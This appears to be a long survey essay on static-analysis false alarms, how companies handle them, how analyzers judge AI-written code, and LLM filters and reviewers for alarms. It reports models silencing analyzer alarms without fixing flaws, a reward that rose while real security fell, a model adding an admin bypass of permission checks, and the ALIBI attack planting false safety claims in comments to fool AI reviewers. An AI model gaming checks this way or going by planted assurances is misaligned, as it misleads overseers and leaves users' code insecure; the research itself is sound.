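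Facebook's developers fixed about 50% of the concurrency errors reported to them, compared with over 70% for Infer's earlier alarms during code review. The company kept the check because concurrency errors are hard to debug and developers said they valued the reports. Under Google's 10% limit, a check that developers acted on only half the time would risk being removed, at least if they complained about the other half instead of silently skipping it.

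### When somebody has to respond

Developers can ignore an alarm only if their company allows it. Google's developers repeatedly ignored compiler warnings, which don't stop a program from compiling, so Google stopped showing them for its main languages. A check now either stops the program from compiling, appears during code review or doesn't appear at all.

Every developer notices an alarm that stops a program from compiling, but a false one prevents them from running correct code. Google therefore requires such checks to have no effective false positives and to concern only correctness, not style. This rules out checks for many serious flaws that an analyzer can't detect with certainty.

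A company can also require people to examine alarms without requiring them to change the code. Facebook does this with Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy flaws in more than 100 million lines of its code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the company tolerates more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed flaw could expose users' data. Security engineers can see every alarm, but the company shields ordinary developers from most of the false ones. Only about a third of Zoncolan's alarm categories run on new code changes. For most of those categories, a security engineer on duty checks the alarm before blocking the change, and only the most reliable categories send comments straight to the developer.

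*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that about 80% of Zoncolan's alarms led to action, and that the tool found 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company detected. Facebook tracks the share of alarms that led to action and the number of flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but people found in other ways, which was about 11. It doesn't try to measure the share of false alarms, because judging every alarm in such a fast-changing codebase would take too long. Tracking missed flaws as well is better than counting effective false positives alone, because a team that deleted a useful check to raise its action rate would probably see more missed flaws. However, neither figure includes flaws that nobody has found yet.

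Developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent have to go through many false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied BkCheck, an analyzer that Tencent built for its own use and runs on every code change. They collected alarms for the three most common kinds of flaw from the company's advertising business between September 2024 and June 2025. Of the 433 alarms in their final set, 328 were false.

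| Kind of flaw | Alarms | False | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pointer that leads nowhere | 136 | 107 | 79% |
| Division by zero | 158 | 139 | 88% |
| Access outside an array | 139 | 82 | 59% |
| Total | 433 | 328 | 76% |

The true share was probably higher. Du and colleagues left out many false alarms because the surrounding code was missing or incomplete, and they estimate that the share would be above 90% with those included. They attribute the high share to Tencent's deliberate choice to examine many false alarms rather than miss a flaw.

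Developers at Tencent have to examine every alarm, so they couldn't stop reading them even though 76% were false, a share far above the point where, by Coverity's account, people should have stopped. A second person checks any alarm the developer judges false. Each examination takes about 10 minutes, so a false alarm takes about 20. At that rate, the 433 alarms take about 127 hours, or 72 minutes for each real flaw. If 90% of the alarms were false, developers would spend over three hours on examinations for each real flaw. The 10 minutes is an estimate from interviews with five employees, but even half of that would add up to a lot of time, so Du and colleagues tested whether language models could filter out the false alarms.

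Tencent's experience shows that developers don't have to end up neglecting a very noisy checker, but the company spent working hours dealing with the false alarms. A business with less money or tighter deadlines might not keep this up. Google generally doesn't require its engineers to use static analysis, so it would have had to impose that requirement on people used to deciding for themselves.

It is less clear how carefully Tencent's reviewers read each alarm. A rule can make them open it and give a reason for dismissing it, but after nine false alarms they may not think hard about the tenth. Du and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that reviewers dismissed real flaws, given the second check and the company's emphasis on security. However, the study's labels come from those same reviews, with a further check by the researchers. A real flaw that two reviewers dismissed and the researchers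 missed would appear in the table as a false alarm. Tencent could measure how often this happens by planting known flaws among the alarms and counting how many its reviewers catch.

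## How well static analyzers judge AI-written code

Most of the evidence on how developers treat alarms comes from code that people wrote. Coding agents may make different mistakes, so the alarms on their code may be more or less accurate. To measure this, researchers must determine which programs are insecure without relying on the analyzer, and they often skip that step. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 182 papers that show a tool can find vulnerabilities, but only 43 that report precision and 39 that report recall.

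Some studies use static analyzers to determine whether AI-written code is vulnerable. *SecDrift* (2026) counts a program as vulnerable if either of two fast, rule-based analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, raises any alarm about it, though it warns that an alarm doesn't show whether anyone could exploit the code.

### Three benchmarks with their own security checks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared the alarms from Semgrep and Bandit with separate judgments of whether each program was secure. Three open-weight models wrote the programs, all in Python. Two were the older Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the third was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is newer and much larger. The programs came from three benchmarks:

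- SecEvalPlus has 140 programming tasks, each with one set of tests for whether the program works and another for whether it is secure.
- BaxBench asks for server applications, then runs each one and attacks it with real exploits. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that need only a single file.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, which its creators kept only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. A language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program works and whether it is secure.

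The RiskyPy labels are the least certain. Two experienced software engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33. One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17. The AI judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, so it was about as reliable as a third engineer would have been. But many of its labels depend on how strict a standard one chooses.

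### Alarms compared with the base rate

The comparison covers only programs that worked. These are the results for DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, with false positive rates worked out from the study's other figures:

| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Share that were insecure (base rate) | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Share of insecure programs flagged (recall) | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |
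| Share of secure programs flagged (false positive rate) | 2% | 36% | 86% |
| Share of flagged programs that were insecure (precision) | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |

An alarm is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general, so precision has to exceed the base rate. The two are related as follows:

precision / base rate = recall / share of all programs flagged

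A tool that flagged programs at random would score about 1 on this ratio. On RiskyPy the ratio was about 1.05 for all three models. On BaxBench it was 0.94 for DeepSeek, where 22 of the 57 flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 68 of all 166. Alarms on DeepSeek's applications therefore didn't help predict whether an attack would succeed. They aren't a sign of safety either, because the gap is small enough to be chance. Alarms were slightly more useful on Qwen2.5-72B's applications, where 68.0% of the flagged ones were exploitable, compared with 61.2% overall.

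On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers' main problem was missed flaws. Depending on the model, 62% to 87% of working programs failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those. Of DeepSeek's working programs, 62.0% were insecure, compared with 61.5% of those that passed both analyzers.

On RiskyPy, the analyzers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged 70% to 86% of the secure ones. RiskyPy is built from tasks that trigger alarms, and a safe solution to such a task often triggers the same rule as an unsafe one. The 86% figure therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often these tools would flag harmless code in an online shop. The recall figures also overstate how well the analyzers detect insecure code, because an insecure program counts as caught even if the alarm was about something else.

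Static analyzers miss these flaws partly because a missing check, such as the ownership check in the invoice feature, often leaves no pattern for a rule to match, as *SPLASH* (2026) points out.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for flaws in programs that static analyzers had passed. Of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, 654 raised no alarm from Bandit or Semgrep. A small language model suggested possible flaws in these files, then wrote and ran attacks on them. The attacks succeeded at least partly on 95 files, or about one in seven. The flaws that both tools missed included predictable random numbers and easily cracked password hashes. The true share could be higher, since a failed attack doesn't prove that a file is secure. But the model also judged its own attacks, and the datasets contain many deliberately vulnerable programs, so the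 figure is weak evidence about ordinary agent-written code.

### Deeper analyzers

CodeQL, an analyzer from GitHub, tracks how data moves between functions, which the simpler rules in Bandit and Semgrep mostly don't do. Lunghi and colleagues left it out because it is too slow to run after every line of code, but others have tested it on AI-written programs.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on programs that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote for CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages with its own security tests. CodeQL caught only 33.6% of the insecure cases. It also flagged 18.0% of the secure ones, so an alarm is evidence of a flaw but not proof.

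Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, found much the same recall using human labels. Reviewers judged 39% of 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, an older model, to be vulnerable. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, while Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%. Both precision figures are well above the 39% base rate, so Semgrep did better here than on BaxBench. The true precision of both tools may be higher still, because the reviewers checked each program for only one kind of flaw, and some of the apparent false alarms could be correct alarms about another.

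CodeQL did worst in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), where it flagged none of 90 programs in which an automatic solver had proved a flaw. Six analyzers, including CodeQL, together flagged two of the programs, and both alarms were about something other than the proven flaw. In a typical case, a C function reserves memory for n four-byte numbers. If the program calculates the size in 32 bits and n is 2^30 + 1, the result wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers.

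This result deserves somewhat less weight for three reasons. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyzer is the standard of comparison. The solver could also give n any value, whereas CodeQL generally needs a path from outside input to the dangerous calculation, which a short, isolated function may not contain. And on a 64-bit computer, that value of n wouldn't cause the size to wrap around.

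*QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL found only 20% of 130 publicly documented vulnerabilities in existing software, so there is little reason to think that AI-written code is unusually hard for it.

### When misses and false alarms trade off

None of the static analyzers in these studies is sound, although people sometimes call such tools "sound but noisy", as if catching every flaw made false alarms unavoidable. Bandit and Semgrep missed 6% to 20% of the insecure programs even on RiskyPy, where the tasks suited them best. They aren't soundy either, because a soundy analyzer still covers most of what a program can do, and they don't.

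Static analyzers can raise many false alarms without catching more real flaws. A tool faces a tradeoff between false alarms and missed flaws only if it can't reduce one without increasing the other, and these tools had not reached that point. On BaxBench, flagging a random third of DeepSeek's applications would have worked about as well as running the analyzers. The most frequent alarm there concerned a network setting that the task required. Deleting the rule behind it would have removed many false alarms without hiding any real flaw in those applications.

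Users face a tradeoff when they choose between existing tools. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, Semgrep caught more flaws than CodeQL but with lower precision. Counting only the programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 76% but cut recall to 30%.

Better rules can reduce both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. *QLCoder* uses a language model to write a new CodeQL query for each known vulnerability. About half of these queries found the vulnerability and raised no false alarm on the repaired version of the software. Writing a query for a known flaw is much easier than anticipating new ones, but the result shows that the underlying analysis can support more accurate rules than the standard set.

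Running the program can help even more. Le and colleagues built a verifier that records what a program does under attack and applies fixed rules to the record. It caught 97.4% of the insecure cases on CWEval and flagged 2.3% of the secure ones. Its advantage over CodeQL is partly unfair, because it received the benchmark's own test inputs and didn't have to discover how to trigger a flaw. Still, undecidability doesn't cause most of the errors on these small programs.

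### What a model does with a false alarm

A language model is more likely than a developer to act on a false alarm, and doing so can break working code.

Lunghi and colleagues studied this with a method called Steering, which runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line of code. If Semgrep raises an alarm, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. If the same alarm comes back, the model starts over. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

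One of BaxBench's requirements conflicts with a Semgrep rule. Each application runs in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and must listen on the address 0.0.0.0 to receive connections from outside. Semgrep flags this setting because opening a server to every network is often a mistake. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, typically by switching to an address reachable only from inside the container.

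With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that the exploits broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but exploits can't break into an unreachable server. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

The models didn't change their code after every alarm. Semgrep also flags requests to web addresses that the program computes at runtime. Many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests, and when Semgrep flagged them, DeepSeek kept the code 53% of the time. It is unclear why DeepSeek often kept its code despite this alarm but changed it in response to the other.

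False alarms of this kind also occur outside network settings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a case in which the analyzer SonarQube flagged an apparently unused part of a Java class. Deleting that part, as SonarQube's documentation instructed, would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube no longer raises the alarm.

A coding agent that runs its own tests might notice that its server had become unreachable and restore the setting. Lunghi and colleagues gave their models no tools for running tests, so the figure of 79 of 83 may overstate the problem for agents. But tests run inside the server's container would still reach the server, and the agent would learn of the failure only after deployment.

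### Solved, broke and silenced

To see what each alarm achieved, Lunghi and colleagues compared every program written with Steering with the same model's unguided program for the same task. They recorded one outcome for each rule that interrupted the model:

| Outcome | Meaning | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | The alarm is gone, and the program works and is now secure | 64 | 15 | 1 |
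| Broke | The program used to work and no longer does | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Silenced | The alarm is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| Did nothing | The alarm remains, or the program was already secure | 220 | 204 | 60 |
| Already broken | The program didn't work without Steering either | 10 | 30 | 12 |

A model that "silenced" an alarm may have fixed the flaw that triggered it while another remained elsewhere in the program, so the term doesn't imply that the model hid a flaw.

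"Did nothing" is more misleading. It takes priority over "broke", so if a false alarm led a model to break a program that was already secure, the table counts the case as "did nothing" and understates the harm from false alarms. The priority rule probably explains why the network rule has only 38 "broke" outcomes across the three models, even though they removed the required setting 79 times.

The outcome depended heavily on how much code the fix affected. One rule requires a safer library for reading XML, a common data format, and the model can usually comply by swapping libraries. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2. Another rule flags Python's eval function, which runs text as code. Removing it often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 of these cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Newer models would probably break fewer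 programs when restructuring them, but that wouldn't help with flaws the analyzer never reports.

### Fewer alarms without more security

On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of giving alarms to each of the three models, making 12 comparisons with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and raised no alarm rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that the separate judge rated secure rose significantly in only 2. The samples were small, so some real gains may have gone undetected, but in 7 of the other 10 comparisons this share fell.

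Both significant gains were for DeepSeek. Steering raised its share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. More of its programs were secure (77.6%, up from 54.3%), though fewer worked (82.2%, down from 96.3%). Another method, which has the model propose and try several repairs after each analysis, raised the share of working, secure programs to 66.2% but generated more than five times as much text as Steering.

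Much of this gain may not require an analyzer. DeepSeek reached 63.5% by criticising and revising its own code. That took 18 times as much generated text as writing the program once, compared with 1.7 times for Steering, so the analyzer mainly reduced the amount of text needed to get the improvement. On the other two benchmarks, no method that used an analyzer produced a significant gain for any model.

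These results cast doubt on studies that use the same analyzer to guide a model and to grade it. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, repeatedly gave GPT-4o the alarms from Bandit and a code-quality tool, and report that security issues, as measured by Bandit, fell from over 40% to 13%. In one of their examples, Bandit flags a function that counts the rows in a database table, because the function inserts the table's name directly into the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and Blyth and colleagues describe the alarm as resolved. But SQLite, the database in the example, accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new query always fails.

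Analyzers can also miss changes that weaken a program's security. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise programs ten times in a row. When a user asked for simpler code, a model deleted a function that validated input. When another user asked for a shortcut for administrators, the model added a way to bypass the permission checks. Semgrep flagged neither change.

Chen and colleagues then rejected every revision that introduced a new Semgrep alarm. By Semgrep's count, no program ended up less secure than it started, but an AI reviewer found that security had worsened in 20.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% when nothing was rejected. The data give little support to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that passing the scan led the model to make riskier changes. Requiring revisions to pass both Semgrep and the program's tests brought the figure back to 12.5%, while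 requiring only the tests gave 22.9%. With just 24 starting programs, these differences could easily be noise, so it is safer to conclude that the Semgrep check didn't prevent the security losses it missed.

Training a model to avoid alarms can widen the gap. Le and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with a reward that depended partly on a static analyzer. The reward rose throughout training, but the share of programs that passed separate tests of function and security eventually declined, ending at 38.8%. A reward based on running attacks against the code gave 49.3%. Averaging the two security rewards gave 57.3%, so the analyzer helped in training as long as the model couldn't succeed by satisfying it alone.

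## Using language models to discard false alarms

Static analyzers raise so many false alarms that researchers and some companies now have a language model read each alarm before developers do and discard the ones that look false. If this works, developers see fewer false alarms and have less reason to ignore the alarms that remain, which would weaken the third step of the pessimistic argument. But the model might discard a correct alarm that nobody looks at again.

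### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

A model can confirm an alarm by finding just one run of the program in which the error occurs, and anyone can check the result by repeating that run. In *VulnSAGE*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 45,440 alarms about memory errors that five static analyzers had raised in 200 popular C and C++ projects. Their system wrote inputs meant to trigger the reported errors and reproduced 104 of them. The projects' maintainers have responded to 26 so far and confirmed 24.

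Discarding an alarm amounts to claiming that no run of the program triggers the error. A failed attempt to trigger the error doesn't prove that, so the alarms that VulnSAGE couldn't reproduce may include many real flaws. A model's explanation doesn't prove it either, because it can be convincing without covering every case.

Adding such a filter to a sound analyzer therefore makes the combination unsound. If a model had filtered Astrée's alarms at Airbus, it might have discarded the correct one about the two hardware readings because its analysis included the check but not the second reading, and Airbus would have lost its guarantee. Most analyzers offer no such guarantee, but the filter still increases the number of flaws that go unreported. If an analyzer reports half of the real flaws and the filter keeps 88% of those, the two together report 44% of the real flaws.

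### The Tencent trial

Du and colleagues tested several filters on their 433 Tencent alarms, 105 of which were correct. They used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since surpassed.

With a simple prompt, the four models discarded only 26% to 52% of the false alarms, along with 16% to 38% of the real bugs. Telling them to reason step by step made all four keep more real bugs but also more false alarms. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped three of the models discard many more false alarms, but all four also discarded slightly more real bugs.

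The best method, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis. The analysis extracts the conditions under which a run could reach the reported error, and the model gathers the surrounding code and judges whether those conditions can all be true at once.

| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept (recall) | Real bugs lost, of 105 | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
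| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | about 26 | $0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98% | 79% | about 22 | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% | about 15 | $0.003 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | about 13 | $0.12 |

The filter took 13 to 58 seconds per alarm, while Tencent's staff take 10 to 20 minutes. Even with Claude Opus 4, filtering the whole set would cost about $52. Reviewers would then have about 112 alarms to read, 92 of them correct. The share of false alarms would fall from 76% to about 17%, below Coverity's target of 20%, but the filter would also discard alarms for 13 real bugs.

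None of the four versions reached the 90% recall that Du and colleagues say companies expect. They suggest replacing one of Tencent's two rounds of review with the filter, so a person would still read every alarm once. They also report that the models' explanations cut the time to review an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3, though some contained mistakes. Reviewers may have been faster because the explanations pointed them to the relevant code, or because they accepted them without checking.

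### The same model can lose few flaws or most of them

Other trials show that filters vary widely in how many real flaws they discard. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had coding agents judge alarms that CodeQL had raised on real Java projects. The agent OpenHands, running GPT-5, discarded 28 of 30 false alarms but also 12 of 18 real flaws. With DeepSeek Chat, the same agent discarded none of 19 real flaws but only 12 of 31 false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4, it discarded 21 of the 31 false alarms and 2 of the 19 real flaws. The samples are small, and one person labelled most of the alarms, but the difference between discarding 12 of 18 real flaws and none of 19 is too large to be due to chance.

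A different agent, SWE-agent, did much better on recent C and C++ alarms. Running Claude Sonnet 4, it removed 21 of 22 false alarms and missed 1 of 28 real flaws. However, some of the rules behind those alarms flag suspicious comments or unused code, which are easier to judge than an attack that crosses several functions.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, gave ten models more help with each CodeQL alarm by including in the prompt the path that data takes from an outside input to the dangerous operation, plus a checklist for that kind of flaw. On alarms from seven real projects, GPT-5 scored 0.955 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Its recall was 0.914, so it missed about 9% of the real flaws, whereas the same model missed two-thirds in Xiong and Zhang's study. The projects, prompts and labels all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say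 which difference mattered most.

Results on artificial test programs are also a poor guide to results on real code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on such a benchmark and 0.372 on the real projects. A company would have to test a filter on its own alarms to find out how many real flaws the filter wrongly discards.

### A kernel bug that looks like a false alarm

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a filter called EVIDENT, in which a language model prepares the evidence and a static analyzer decides whether to discard each alarm. They tested it on 200 alarms about Android kernel drivers, the parts of the operating system that control hardware such as sound chips. Forty of the alarms pointed to real bugs.

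One of those bugs, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
long value = number supplied by the user
if value > 16: stop with an error
int n = value
for i = 1, 2, ... while i < n:
    write to items[i]
```

The array has 16 items, numbered 0 to 15, and the check seems to keep the loop inside it. But `value` has 64 bits and `n` has only 32, and the check sets no lower limit. An attacker can supply −(2^32 − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the check. Storing it in `n` keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here has the same effect as adding 2^32:

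−(2^32 − 17) + 2^32 = 17

The loop then runs until i is 16 and writes past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter that let a language model decide had both missed this bug, although the vendor had already patched it.

Frama-C's plug-in Eva can catch this error, because it over-approximates the range of `value` and follows it through the check and the conversion. But analyzing a whole kernel that precisely is impractical, so EVIDENT has the model isolate the relevant part:

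1. The analyzer that raised the alarm supplies the untrusted input, the place where the error would occur, and the path between them.
2. The model writes a small test program that creates the objects the driver expects and then calls the real driver code. It can look up definitions in the kernel's source.
3. Any number that the test program passes to the driver must be able to take every value its type allows. The model chooses where an input enters but not its range.
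4. EVIDENT checks the test program. It confirms that no input has lost part of its range before the driver code starts, that Eva reaches the place of the reported error, and that the analysis hasn't skipped a step on the reported path and rejoined it later. If a check fails, the model gets the details and tries again.
5. Eva analyzes the test program. EVIDENT discards the alarm only if every check has passed and Eva rules out the error. If Eva can't rule it out or runs out of time, the alarm stays.

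The checks are necessary because the model can build a mistaken assumption into the test program. In the example, it might limit `value` to between 0 and 16 because normal use of the driver stays in that range. Eva would then correctly find no error in the test program, so EVIDENT would discard an alarm about a real bug.

### What the model's judgement costs

Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two filters that let the model decide. BugLens is an earlier system that guides a model through structured reasoning about each alarm. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source. They also ran Codex with an instruction to give priority to not losing bugs. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

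| Filter | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT, but they discarded 27.5% to 45.0% of the real bugs. With three other models, EVIDENT removed 78 to 98 false alarms and again discarded no real bugs. Across all four models, it removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms.

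Accuracy is a misleading measure here because discarding all 200 alarms would score 80%, higher than every filter in the table. In the Tencent trial, LineVul, an older machine-learning tool, discarded every alarm and scored 76%.

Developers couldn't tell from the remaining alarms which of these filters had lost bugs. EVIDENT leaves 98 alarms, of which 41% are correct, and BugLens leaves 59, of which 44% are correct. Developers might well prefer BugLens's list because it is shorter and slightly more precise, but it is missing 14 bugs that EVIDENT keeps. Examining EVIDENT's 25 additional false alarms would take about four hours at ten minutes each, which is little time for 14 bugs in an operating system. Running EVIDENT costs about $0.50 and takes about ten minutes of computing per alarm.

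Li and colleagues also removed parts of EVIDENT to see which ones kept it from losing bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input ranges and nothing checked its test programs, the filter lost nine bugs. Requiring full ranges reduced this to one, and checking the test programs caught the error behind that one. In another version, GPT-5.5 saw Eva's results and made the final decision itself. This version lost four bugs and removed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT. In three of the four lost bugs, GPT-5.5 was wrong about how C handles integers.

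### Why EVIDENT gives no guarantee

Eva's analysis covers every run of the test program, but EVIDENT would be sound only if every run of the driver that triggers the reported error had a counterpart in that program. The checks don't prove this. They can detect that the model has narrowed the range of a single number, but can miss restrictions on how several inputs relate to each other. They confirm that Eva reaches the places on the reported path, but not that the untrusted value travels through them. The model also decides which objects to create and how to connect them, so the analysis could miss a bug that needs a different arrangement. Proving that no error-triggering run has been lost would require a precise analysis of the whole driver, which was impractical to begin with.

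Models can help an analyzer without this risk if they propose something the analyzer can check against the original program. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model suggests loop invariants, and Frama-C checks whether they hold in the program itself. Frama-C rejects wrong invariants, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't hide any bugs.

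The test results don't rule out a substantial miss rate either. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 real bugs, but if it lost 7% on average, the chance of that result would still be about 5.5% (0.93^40), just above the usual 5% cutoff for rejecting a hypothesis.

The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests. One analyzer found 39 of the 40 bugs, all in two groups of drivers, so the bugs may be unusually similar. Li and colleagues had debugged the checks on the same 200 alarms, although with a different model. They also ran each filter three times and reported the majority result, which would hide a bug that EVIDENT lost in only one run. They assume that the model is trying to do the task, so the results wouldn't apply to a model that deliberately wrote a misleading test program. Still, EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs, while the most careful competing filter using GPT-5.5 lost 11, and that difference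 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

VulnSAGE is a compromise between the two designs. The model interprets the code, but it must cite the facts about the program that its interpretation relies on, such as which object a function received. Program analysis then checks those facts. Chen and colleagues found that VulnSAGE, using GPT-5.5, rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. It kept all 50 defects from artificial test cases and 35 of the 40 from real software. On one set of 48 alarms, it accepted 4 false alarms with the fact check and 14 without it. But the check can't detect when the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

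### Why filtering worked better at Tencent

At Tencent, the best method removed 94% to 98% of false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of real bugs. On the kernel alarms, filters that let the newer GPT-5.5 decide which alarms to discard removed only 77% to 79% of false alarms and discarded more real bugs. Any explanation for the difference is tentative, because Li and colleagues didn't test LLM4PFA and Du and colleagues didn't test EVIDENT.

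The Tencent alarms were probably easier to judge than the kernel alarms. Tencent's analyzer scans code without compiling it, and Du and colleagues say that most of its alarms involve only short fragments of code. The alarms on which every filter failed were in functions that were on average 96 lines longer than those in the dataset as a whole. Kernel drivers depend heavily on distant code. In one kernel alarm, a build setting had switched off the branch containing the reported error, and a model reading only the function would not see that setting.

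The kinds of bug also differed. More than a third of the Tencent alarms were about division by zero, which almost all the filters handled best. Many of the kernel alarms required the model to follow an attacker's input through several functions and to know what happens when a number doesn't fit in its variable.

The proportion of alarms that were real bugs explains little of the difference between the Tencent and kernel results, since it was 24% at Tencent and 20% in the kernel set. This proportion affects a filter's accuracy and precision but has no direct effect on the share of real bugs the filter keeps.

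The true losses at Tencent could be higher than 12% to 25% because of how the alarms were labeled. Du and colleagues left out alarms that reviewers couldn't resolve, which were probably among the hardest. People labeled the rest by reading the code, and they can make the same mistakes as a model. If Tencent's reviewers had seen the kernel bug with the negative number, they might well have called the alarm false, and a filter that discarded it would have been credited with removing a false alarm.

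### Models check alarms more than assurances

A filter often gives the model other findings from the analyzer along with the alarm, such as a note that an earlier line limits a value. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such notes are wrong. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its patched version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors made a total of 16,572 judgements about whether functions were vulnerable.

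Some of the notes that came with the functions were true. Others were false assurances, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, or false alarms, which claimed that a patched function lacked a check it contained. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that merely drawing attention to an operation wouldn't affect the result.

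False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. For deepseek-chat, that share fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes they raised it. After a false alarm, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the patched functions, compared with 67% after true notes. Typically, the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points over no notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

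Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison on seven new models, with the hypothesis and analysis fixed beforehand. On average, false assurances moved the models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

The models could often recognise a false assurance but usually didn't check it unless asked. When judging functions, deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of its answers after false alarms and 28% after false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Showing it such refutations before it judged the function raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to work even better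 at first, but most of the gain disappeared on new functions.

The separate check also rejected 45% of the analyzer's true warnings, so a filter built on it might discard many correct alarms. Liu and Gao tested this on only one model, and throughout the study they gave the models single functions without the surrounding code. An agent that can search the whole codebase might do better.

These results are compatible with those of Lunghi and colleagues, whose models usually removed a required network setting after a false alarm about it, because the two studies involved different kinds of false alarm. The alarm in Lunghi and colleagues' study described the code correctly, and only the task's requirements made the setting harmless. Liu and Gao's alarms wrongly reported that a check was missing when the model could see it.

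An author who wants to get a flaw past an AI reviewer can put false safety claims in the code's comments. Liu and Gao cite a 2026 study called ALIBI in which attackers did this, and their claims included fake reports from analysis tools. Separating the code from comments that the model couldn't verify was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them.

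## AI code reviewers that accept misses to avoid false alarms

A language model can also look for flaws itself instead of judging an analyzer's alarms. Such a reviewer reads the change and other parts of the codebase, may run the program, and guesses what the author wanted the code to do. On the invoice feature, it might notice that the shop's other pages check who owns a record, or it might log in as one customer and request another's invoice. Either could reveal the missing ownership check, even though nobody wrote a specification.

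The drawback of an AI reviewer is that it covers no definite set of flaws. According to the documentation for Sashiko, which reviews changes to the Linux kernel, the tool may find a bug on one run and miss it on another with the same input. Nobody can claim that such a tool is sound. Its builders trade precision against recall, and they have to estimate both by testing.

OpenAI favoured precision for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted modestly lower recall to keep developers' trust, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They designed the reviewer on the assumption that the third step of the pessimistic argument is correct, and tried to avoid the outcome it predicts.

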